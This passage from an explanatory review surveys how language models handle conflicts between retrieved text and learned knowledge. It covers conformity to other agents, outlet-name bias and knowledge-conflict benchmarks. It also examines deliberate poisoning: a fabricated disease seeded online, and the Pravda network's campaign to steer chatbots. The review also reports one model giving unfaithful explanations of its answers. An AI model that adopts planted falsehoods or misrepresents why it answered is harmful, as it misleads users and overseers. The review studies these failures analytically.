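| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

In the last column, a model can lose its correct answer only by rejecting the group's, which is close to the opposite of conformity. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity and describe it as doubt that the model has built up about the group. Some distrust of agents with a poor record is reasonable, but these models had found the right answer alone, so they should have been able to keep it when the group agreed.

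Following the group after a run of correct answers is also easier to defend than the middle column suggests. If six agents have been right in every earlier round, their answer is good evidence, and even careful readers would sometimes be wrong because they trusted it.

Agreement also helped the models when the group was right. Qwen2 72B corrected 56.1% of the answers it had got wrong alone and gave up 28.9% of those it had got right. Llama 3.1 405B was harder to move in either direction, correcting 29.0% and giving up 10.0%. Qwen2 7B copied the group almost regardless of whether it was right, correcting 98.7% and giving up 95.3%. The gap between the two rates shows how well a model can tell a correct majority from a wrong one, and for Qwen2 7B it was about three points.

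The size of the majority had a strong but inconsistent effect. When the majority shrank from six agents to three, with the other three dissenting, the share of correct answers that Llama 3 70B lost by rejecting a correct group fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, and much of that drop came with the first dissenter. But in Qwen2 72B, a single dissenter raised the share of correct answers lost to a previously reliable group from about 30% to 39.9%.

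Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain 514 of the answers in which they had apparently yielded to social influence. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether the group affected its answer.

When six agents give the same answer, that answer also appears in the context six times. A second username made little difference to the answers of Schuster and colleagues' models, so part of the conformity here may be repetition bias. It would be useful to compare these results with one agent repeating its answer six times, or with a single line reporting that all six agents agreed. The models here are also old, with none more recent than 2024, and the larger versions within a family generally kept more of their correct answers.

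### Agreement stated as a percentage

A prompt can report a consensus without repeating any text. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), a model judges which of two responses is more coherent after reading that 85% of people believe one of them is better. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same sentence with a random figure between 60% and 90%, which could show whether a larger majority has a larger effect.

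*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives a model two opinions and attributes first one, then the other, to the majority. A model that chooses the same opinion both times shows no effect. One that chooses the majority opinion both times shows a bandwagon effect, and one that chooses the minority opinion both times shows a snob effect. An advantage of this test is that neither opinion needs to be correct.

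How much a stated percentage should matter depends almost entirely on whether the people counted judged independently. If 100 people judged separately and each was right only 55% of the time, an 85 to 15 split would make the majority's choice more than a million times as likely as the alternative. If they had all read the same review, the split would be worth about as much as one opinion. The figure in these prompts was invented, but the model had no way to detect that.

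In Omar and colleagues' medical study, models accepted false claims less often when the prompt appealed to the claims' popularity. This would fit with the idea that repeated text influences models more than reported agreement does, but the medical prompts also differed in ways that could have made the models more sceptical.

### Named outlets and their reputations

Schuster and colleagues invented their sources to exclude what models had learned about real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied that learned knowledge directly. The researchers gave 12 small and medium-sized models pairs of articles with the same meaning, attributed the two articles in each pair to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research journals and online shops. If only the content mattered, each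 source should have won about half the time.

The larger models clearly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences changed sensibly with the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. The preferences also depended on recognising the source's name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck.

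When Khan and colleagues replaced the names with follower counts, some models favoured accounts with more followers and others those with fewer. In contrast, all the models Schuster and colleagues tested had tended to favour the larger accounts. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between articles.

Khan and colleagues also tested models on real news from AllSides, a website that collects coverage from the left, centre and right. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article from each group and picked one. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices considerably, and so did swapping the names without changing the articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and still did so when those outlets' names appeared above right-leaning articles.

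Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar lean in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event, and calculated an index:

citation preference = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

The index was 9.15% for GPT-4o and ranged from 4.97% to 10.64% across the five. The highest value, for Qwen2.5 14B, means that about 55.3% of its citations went to the left-leaning articles and 44.7% to the others. That is roughly 24% more citations for the left, not 10.64% more, as Dai and colleagues describe it. They attribute the lean to the outlets' names rather than the content, based on experiments that removed or swapped the names. The models recognised an outlet's political leaning almost perfectly from its name but did poorly from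 the text alone.

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets to cite. ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most often, and rarely cited Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. The pattern was less clear in Gemini, which took 99.4% of its citations from outside the list.

These experiments can't show that the preferences are mistaken, because they don't compare each outlet's influence with its accuracy. An outlet's name is useful evidence if the outlet has a good record. When two articles differ only in their label, the name is evidence of how accurate the article is likely to be, but not of how well it is written.

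The preferences don't seem to come from simple repetition in training. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. This rules out the explanation that models simply prefer the outlets that appear most often with that phrase. But the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, and an outlet can earn a reputation without the phrase.

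Models with strong preferences also ranked the outlets in much the same order. Khan and colleagues think this may be because the models were trained on some of the same web text. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If three chatbots favor the same newspaper and it is wrong about the lighthouse, all three may give 1862, and their agreement would be little better evidence than one chatbot's answer.

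## When does retrieved text override what the model learned?

A retrieved page can override a model's default answer even when that answer was right, but how often this happens depends heavily on the test. In the standard test, the prompt's first sentence states that London is the capital of Poland. The answer "London" follows the context, and "Warsaw" is what the model memorised. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a mistake, a correction or a premise to accept for the sake of argument, so answering "London" isn't always bad judgement.

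### The origin of the test

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The altered version said Taiwan, and the question asked whom the country fought in the First World War. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, then calculated

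memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

They fine-tuned versions of T5, an early language model, to answer questions from passages. On questions from the fine-tuning data, or similar ones, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest version (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion). It was far lower when the correct answer had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, which means that much of this "memory" came from fine-tuning.

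The ratio leaves out answers that match neither version. After one substitution, a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". The model had previously given the right translation, "the crazy chicken", but now answered "the oiled bird".

The Poland prompt comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which put the conflict in a single sentence and tested 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. Training data for Pythia, one of the model families tested, is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and city appeared in it. Models gave the memorised capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, and larger models gave it more often overall.

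Models also adopted a rarely mentioned false city, such as Palikir, more readily than a common one, such as Beijing. But Longpre and colleagues had found that models adopted popular people's names more often than less popular ones, at least on questions close to the fine-tuning data. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so neither result supports a general rule about famous names.

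Yu and colleagues also changed which capital Pythia-1.4B gave by altering one attention head (a component that carries information between words) that promoted the memorised capital. Reversing and shrinking the head's output made the model give the false capital on 88% of prompts and the memorised one on 4%. The method may not work on other prompts, because later work described by Fouilhé and colleagues found that such heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

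### The test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 open models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries and smaller sets of prompts about athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between model size and this rate was 0.48 for capitals and 0.53 for all six kinds of fact together. This is partly because larger models had memorised more of the facts. When nothing contradicted the facts, Pythia's accuracy across the six kinds rose from 13% in the smallest version to 53% in the largest. Capitals are a fairer test of resistance because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of them.

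Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

How often a country was mentioned clearly mattered in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital for 10.9% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 74.5% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did so for 11.4% and 9.3%.

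Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing effect. Qwen3 trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so it may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well enough that further mentions made no difference. Alternatively, their frequency estimates from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news may not match Qwen3's private training data.

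Smaller Qwen3 models complicate both explanations. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters were reportedly trained on the same amount of text as the larger ones, yet both showed a strong frequency effect with the same estimates. Poor estimates alone would probably have hidden the effect in the smaller models too. Extensive training is a better explanation if only the larger models could store the rarer facts reliably. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital less than 3% of the time in every frequency group, which left little room for a difference. But its base version gave the memorised capital 21–32% of the time and showed no frequency effect either, so low rates can't explain that result.

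### More text, repeated text and different wording

Replacing the one false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more often. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%. Some older models barely changed because they already followed the single sentence more than 90% of the time.

Extra text can change which answer a model prefers even if it adds nothing to the claim. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's preference for the false capital rose from 29% to 93% of prompts. But the same paragraph lowered the rate by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. The fluent passage raised the rate in every family, so its content probably mattered as well as its length.

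They also repeated the false statement two, four and eight times, but only in Pythia models. With two copies, every model preferred the false capital on 85–97% of prompts, and further copies added little. The table shows the rates with one copy, and with one copy reworded to deny the claim ("The capital of Poland is not London").

| Pythia model (parameters) | Prefers the false capital after one false statement | Prefers it after the denial |
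|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 97% |
| 410 million | 89% | 81% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4 billion | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 23% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model chose London about as often when the prompt denied the claim as when the prompt asserted it. It was apparently copying a city it had just read, so a high rate of following the context doesn't necessarily mean that a model has accepted the claim. The larger models responded to the word "not". Yet a second copy of the false statement, which adds no evidence, raised even the 2.8-billion-parameter model's rate of following the context from 29% to at least 85%. This is a large repetition bias, like the one Schuster and colleagues found with duplicated tables.

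The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital on 0.0% of prompts in the usual question-and-answer form, but on 95.0% when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest such difference as 80 points, while its detailed results give 95. The model had evidently learned the capitals. "Of course" may have made the prompt look like a statement of common knowledge, which is more likely to continue with the true capital.

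All the models received these prompts as plain text, without the formatting that chat products use, and had to answer without reasoning first. The results therefore show how models continue a text, and a chatbot could behave differently.

### Confidence, and how wrong the claim looks

A careful reader would be more likely to doubt a page if they were already sure of the answer or if the page said something absurd. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether language models do the same, using more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. For each question, the researchers took a real document containing the correct answer and changed that answer by varying amounts. They changed doses to between a tenth of the true value and ten times as much, and a name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

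The following rates cover cases where either the model's initial answer or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Adopted a wrong document over its own right answer | Adopted a right document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

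The abstract's claim that models override correct knowledge more than 60% of the time is true only of the two GPT models. Claude Opus accepted incorrect documents about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted correct ones equally often, so a model can resist false text without making less use of correct text.

Models were somewhat less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their initial answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave its answer without the document. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model.

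Models also adopted the altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. Small errors are therefore the most likely to get through, and a dose that is 50% too high can still do harm. A model can also reject a correct page because the truth is far from its own answer. Longpre and colleagues found similar resistance in T5, which kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when they replaced a number or date with a name, but only on questions close to its fine-tuning data.

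Newer models don't always show this dependence on what they learned. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a question, usually about a film, book or other creative work, and one sentence that contradicted the correct answer. The study divided its 450 questions into three groups by how popular their subjects were on Wikipedia. In another version, the model answered first, then read the sentence in a second message. The table shows how often models adopted the false answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions, with the models told to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

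| Model | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After own answer, least popular | After own answer, most popular | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
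| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Popularity hardly mattered in four of the five models when the sentence came alone, but in most models it mattered more after the model had stated its own answer. That change may come partly from the statement in the second message that a new source disagreed. Many of the questions also involved no conflict, because the model didn't know the answer. Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62.0% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek V3 only 39.6%.

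The last column shows that the commercial models could ignore the sentence when instructed to, so their near-total agreement with it under the bare prompt probably came from treating that prompt as a reading exercise.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) compared questions about events before and after the models' training cutoffs. Each question came with a passage that supported a true answer, a false answer or neither, and the ordinary prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect. GPT-5.1 repeated the passage's false answer 42.7% of the time for events before the cutoff and 92.0% of the time for events after it, where the models could rarely answer unaided. The two sets of questions differ in subject and difficulty, but missing knowledge is the most obvious reason for a gap this large.

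*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) covers the extreme case, in which a model has learned nothing about the question. Claude Opus 5 was asked for the colour codes of items in an artificial lookup task, where it could also decline to answer. It gave the false code in all 60 trials when plain text in the prompt stated it, and in 57 of 60 when a tool returned it, which is how search results often reach a model. In an earlier exploratory test, it adopted the code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when added information marked the record as unchecked. A repeat of the tool-result test four days later produced only 7 of 24, so such small samples are a poor basis for exact rates.

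### What search decides before the model reads

In all these experiments the researchers chose the text the model was given, whereas a search system has to find pages, rank them and pass a few to the model, often as short extracts. A page that isn't passed on can't affect the answer, however reliable it is.

Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system made the effect of ranking explicit by weighting each passage according to how well it matched the question. Suppose a search about the lighthouse at Orsby Head finds a copy of the guidebook, with a weight of 0.6, and the harbour record, with a weight of 0.4. If each page makes its own date 90% likely, then

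P(1862) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

If the system passes on only the top result, the probability rises to 0.90. The available evidence hasn't changed, but the model no longer receives the page that contradicts the guidebook. Ranking by relevance doesn't necessarily put the more accurate page first, since the guidebook may match the words of the question better.

Extracts can remove evidence too. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) collected the top ten Google results for each of its questions and reported that the automatic snippets often left out the information needed to resolve a disagreement. An extract from a page about the lighthouse might give the date as 1862 but omit the next sentence, which corrects it.

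Other pages in the context can also reduce the influence of a false one. When Wu and colleagues included four related documents alongside the altered one, GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with the wrong one in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. But Claude Opus also used a correct document less often, falling from 90.1% to 77.8%. When retrieved pages conflict with each other, the problems of counting and copying also arise.

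The position of the false statement also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues surrounded the false capital with about 512 tokens of true statements about other countries. Pythia-1.4B preferred the false capital on 29.6% of prompts when the false statement came first and on only 7.8% when it was in the middle. This resembles "lost in the middle", a known weakness in which models make less use of information halfway through a long context. But with the paragraph about plant cells, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital on 92.5% of prompts when the false statement came first and on 40.7% when it came directly before the question. So the text nearest the question doesn't always have the most influence, at least in these small models.

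The adoption rates in these experiments are not error rates in everyday use, because a model can adopt a false claim from a search only if the search returns it. If searches returned only a false passage for 5% of questions about older events, and GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of those claims, about 2% of its answers about older events would be false for this reason. The experiments measure how often the model adopts a false claim, but not how often a search returns only a false passage.

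### The trade-off

A model that always copied its retrieved passage would be right exactly as often as the passage was. A model that ignored every passage would never pick up errors from them, but it also couldn't use them to update what it had learned.

The ClashEval results give a rough idea of how good retrieval must be to help. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. With a wrong document, it kept its right answer 32.7% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 0.467 × 0.327 ≈ 15%. If c is the share of documents that are correct,

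accuracy with retrieval ≈ 0.94c + 0.15(1 − c)

This exceeds 46.7% once c is above about 40%. For Claude Opus, the threshold is about 29%, because it followed wrong documents less often. These thresholds are low because the models couldn't answer most of the questions correctly without retrieval. On questions a model already answers perfectly, retrieval can only lower accuracy.

One way to choose between the two answers is to compare the model's confidence in each. Wu and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, adjusting for its tendency to be more confident when given a document, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from trusting a wrong document fell from 30.4% of cases to 10.7%, while errors from distrusting a right one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

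Telling a model to check the passage can make both kinds of error worse. Lai and Huang compared their ordinary prompt with one that told the model to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base its answer mainly on that passage. The results below are for events before the training cutoff.

| Model | False answers adopted, ordinary prompt | False answers adopted, checking prompt | Correct with a true passage, ordinary prompt | Correct with a true passage, checking prompt |
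|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

When given true passages, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost correct answers mostly by declining to answer. They often gave up an answer that had been right under the ordinary prompt when the passage was false. Checking that a passage is coherent and relevant doesn't help much if the model must then give it priority, because such a passage can still be false.

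Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. With this warning, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost to false passages under the checking prompt, and all five models' accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of their accuracy under the ordinary prompt. But a warning can't supply facts a model never learned. On 902 questions about newer events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers with the warning, compared with 82.3% under the ordinary prompt. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the passages and judged the replies, and no person checked its labels, so small differences deserve less weight than large ones.

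A model can give both answers when retrieved text conflicts with what it learned. *Don't Pick a Winner* proposes this approach, with a confidence for each fact the model recalls and an explicit prior for how far to trust the context. For the lighthouse, such a system could report that the retrieved page gives 1862 and the model recalls 1874, with a probability for each date.

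## What has happened with public chatbots and live search?

Researchers who test a public chatbot from outside see the question, the answer and sometimes a list of links, but they usually can't see whether the system searched the web, which pages the search returned or what was in the training data. They therefore struggle to explain why a chatbot repeated a false claim, even when they know who put the claim online. Two cases, an invented eye disease and a network of pro-Russian websites, have drawn much of the attention.

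### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease, bixonimania, to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. The disease supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she made up a university and a named researcher because she expected AI systems to give weight to such sources. She also used the disease's name in blog posts so it would appear in more than one place.

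The first blog post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", appeared on Medium on 16 March 2024. A preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) followed on 26 April, and a second on 6 May. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictional L. Izgubljenovic and three co-authors, describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. It sorts them into skin types lettered up to Z, although the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red.

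The reference list is less obviously a joke. Three of its nine entries have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before anyone had used the word. Someone who only skimmed the list would think several other groups had already studied the disease.

Chatbots soon described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature* of 7 April 2026, dates several answers to April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* adds that the search engine Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000.

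Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström's account of the symptom questions is less alarming than most retellings. When she described only red or pink eyelids, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned long hours at a screen. By then she had described most of the disease's definition, and few real conditions would have fit her description as well.

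Human experts repeated the claim too. On 27 November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported that patients with more severe darkening spent more time at screens. In discussing this result, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cited one of the fake papers. *Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026. According to Hindustan Times, it did so only after *Nature* contacted it. The preprint server has since taken down both preprints.

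Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* paper made chatbots treat the disease as more real. This is plausible because a search could now return a peer-reviewed paper as well as the preprints. The paper took its claim from a preprint, so it added no independent evidence. To show that the paper changed chatbots' answers, someone would need to compare replies to the same questions from before and after its publication.

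### Training data or live search?

Chatbots that described bixonimania in April 2024 probably found it through live search. Developers usually finish collecting pretraining text months before they release a model, so a blog post written in March was probably not in the training data. Osmanovic Thunström planned the project around the Common Crawl archive, but the answers came too soon for the archive to be the likely source. She also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time.

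The dates also weaken the popular explanation that the chatbots' false answers came from academic papers. The second preprint can't explain any answer given in April, and the first was online for only the last five days of that month. Any answer given before then must have relied on the blog posts or on the question itself. Copilot's wording resembles the second preprint, which also calls the disease rare and the phenomenon intriguing, but that preprint wasn't public yet. It also doesn't contain Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000. The figure might come from the first blog post, given that post's title, or Perplexity might have generated it without a source.

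Chatbots sometimes make up a description for an unfamiliar name, so the team needed a control, such as questions about a second fake disease with no pages at all, to show how much the planted text contributed. To test the effect of academic form, they could have described one disease only in blogs and another only in a preprint. To test whether it mattered that nothing online contradicted the hoax, they could have invented another disease and also published a page stating that it did not exist. Because they used a single disease and several kinds of page about it, the results cannot separate these explanations.

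Chatbots' later answers also changed in a way consistent with live search. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that, around the time of the *Nature* article, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe. About a month later, the outlet asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes. None mentioned bixonimania, and when asked about it directly, all three answered that it wasn't a real disease.

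A columnist for Hindustan Times got a different reply from ChatGPT at about the same time. ChatGPT didn't recognise the word and guessed that it was a misspelling, internet slang or a joke. If the model had learned that bixonimania was a disease, it would probably have described it as one. A single reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model had learned little about the hoax in training. The firmer replies to Straight Arrow News could have come from searches that found the news coverage.

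Researchers could settle most of this with a log of the pages each chatbot retrieved in April 2024 and its answers to the same questions with search turned off. The word has no other use, so developers of newer models could search their training data for it.

### How many people received the diagnosis?

The documented chatbot answers about bixonimania come from questions that researchers and journalists asked, and Osmanovic Thunström gives no count of ordinary users. In a popular version of the story, chatbots diagnosed millions of people with the disease. The headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, on a nursing website, puts the number in the thousands.

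The "millions" may come from figures about chatbot health questions in general. Scientific American introduces the interview by noting that millions of people turn to chatbots for medical advice every day, and the nursing website reports that more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information. Presumably, nearly all of them were asking about something other than bixonimania. Only someone who asked about it by name, or who first worked through the more likely causes of pink eyelids, had much chance of hearing of it. Only the companies' own chat logs could show how many people did.

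### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes them as republishing material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and puts their output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 9,900 a day. Pulse-Z cites a lower estimate for that year from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which counted roughly 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day by May 2025. The sites appear independent but largely copy the same sources, so agreement among them is little stronger evidence than a single source.

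According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade human readers directly. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. It can work by getting text into chatbots' training data or into the search engines they use.

The best-known evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. According to United24 Media, NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, labelled innocent, leading and malign. This produced 45 answers per chatbot, or 450 in all, which implies 15 claims.

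According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers (about 151), identified it as disinformation in 48.2% (about 217) and gave no clear verdict in 18.2% (about 82).

A chatbot that repeated a false claim didn't necessarily get it from the Pravda network. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to the network's false stories, and some answers that correctly rejected a claim also cited misleading sources. Even if all 56 of those answers were false, another 95 false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots gave no sources, so some of their answers may have relied on Pravda pages without showing it. But the network copies most of its material, and a chatbot could have found the same claim in the source the network copied.

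NewsGuard had found a similar rate a year earlier with other websites. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes the audit, which tested ten chatbots with nearly 600 prompts about 19 false claims from a network of sites posing as American local news outlets. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Finding similar rates with different sites suggests that the rate depends at least partly on how NewsGuard chooses claims and writes prompts.

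### Why a later audit found 5%

A group of academics tested the grooming theory and found a much lower rate of disinformation. From Manchester and Bern, they put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times on four computers to allow for variation between answers, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, so some answers that referred to such a site didn't repeat disinformation.

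| Audit | Chatbots | Prompts | Answers repeating false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 10 | Nearly 600 in total, about 19 false claims | About a third |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 45 per chatbot, about 15 false claims | 33.5% |
| European academics, October 2025 | 4 | 13 per chatbot, with repeated runs | 5% |

The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's 2025 prompts were leading or malign, and a chatbot is more likely to repeat a false claim when asked for an article defending it than when asked whether it is true. If NewsGuard's innocent questions had produced false answers only 5% of the time, the leading and malign prompts would have had to average about 48% for the overall rate to reach 33.5%. Both findings could then be right for different users. Riddle adds that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, which makes this explanation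 hard to check.

*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), lists one of NewsGuard's claims as a neutral question about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, banned the social network Truth Social. None of the chatbots' answers to this question referred to a Pravda site.

With so few claims, the choice of claims also has a large effect on the result. With 13 prompts, a single question that always drew a false answer would give a rate of 7.7%, more than the 5% the academics found. Asking each question on several computers gives a better estimate for that question but doesn't make the set of questions more representative. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, each claim could change the overall rate by up to 6.7 percentage points. Neither study drew its questions from what users ask, so their overall rates don't estimate how often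 chatbots repeat Russian propaganda to the public.

Time may also have mattered, because journalists and fact-checkers wrote about several of the claims in the seven months between the publication of the two audits. In November 2025, UTS published an informal re-test of two of them, the Truth Social ban and a story that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both as false and linked to fact-checks. The re-test consisted of a handful of questions to two chatbots, and it can't show whether the models or the search results had improved.

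### Data voids

The academics found that chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites mostly for questions with little coverage elsewhere. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation into chatbots that surface Russian state media, uses the term "data void" for a subject with few search results from legitimate sources.

In a void, a small amount of false text can have a large effect because a search passes only a few pages to the model. Suppose four web pages repeat the guidebook's wrong date for the lighthouse at Orsby Head, and the search passes on five pages. If 400 pages gave an opening date and the search picked five at random, at least one of the four false pages would reach the model in about one search in twenty. If only five pages gave a date, all four false pages would reach it every time. Real search engines rank pages instead of picking at random, but they can't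 return a correction if nobody has written one.

The wording of a question can create a void even on a well-covered subject. Lawfare describes how fringe outlets spread a false story using the same distinctive terms, until systems that summarise the web repeat it. Thousands of reliable pages may discuss Zelensky, but a search for an invented event involving him brings up the pages that mention that event. Until fact-checkers respond, most of those pages may be copies of the story. At first, everything written about bixonimania came from the person who invented the word, so it was a nearly perfect void.

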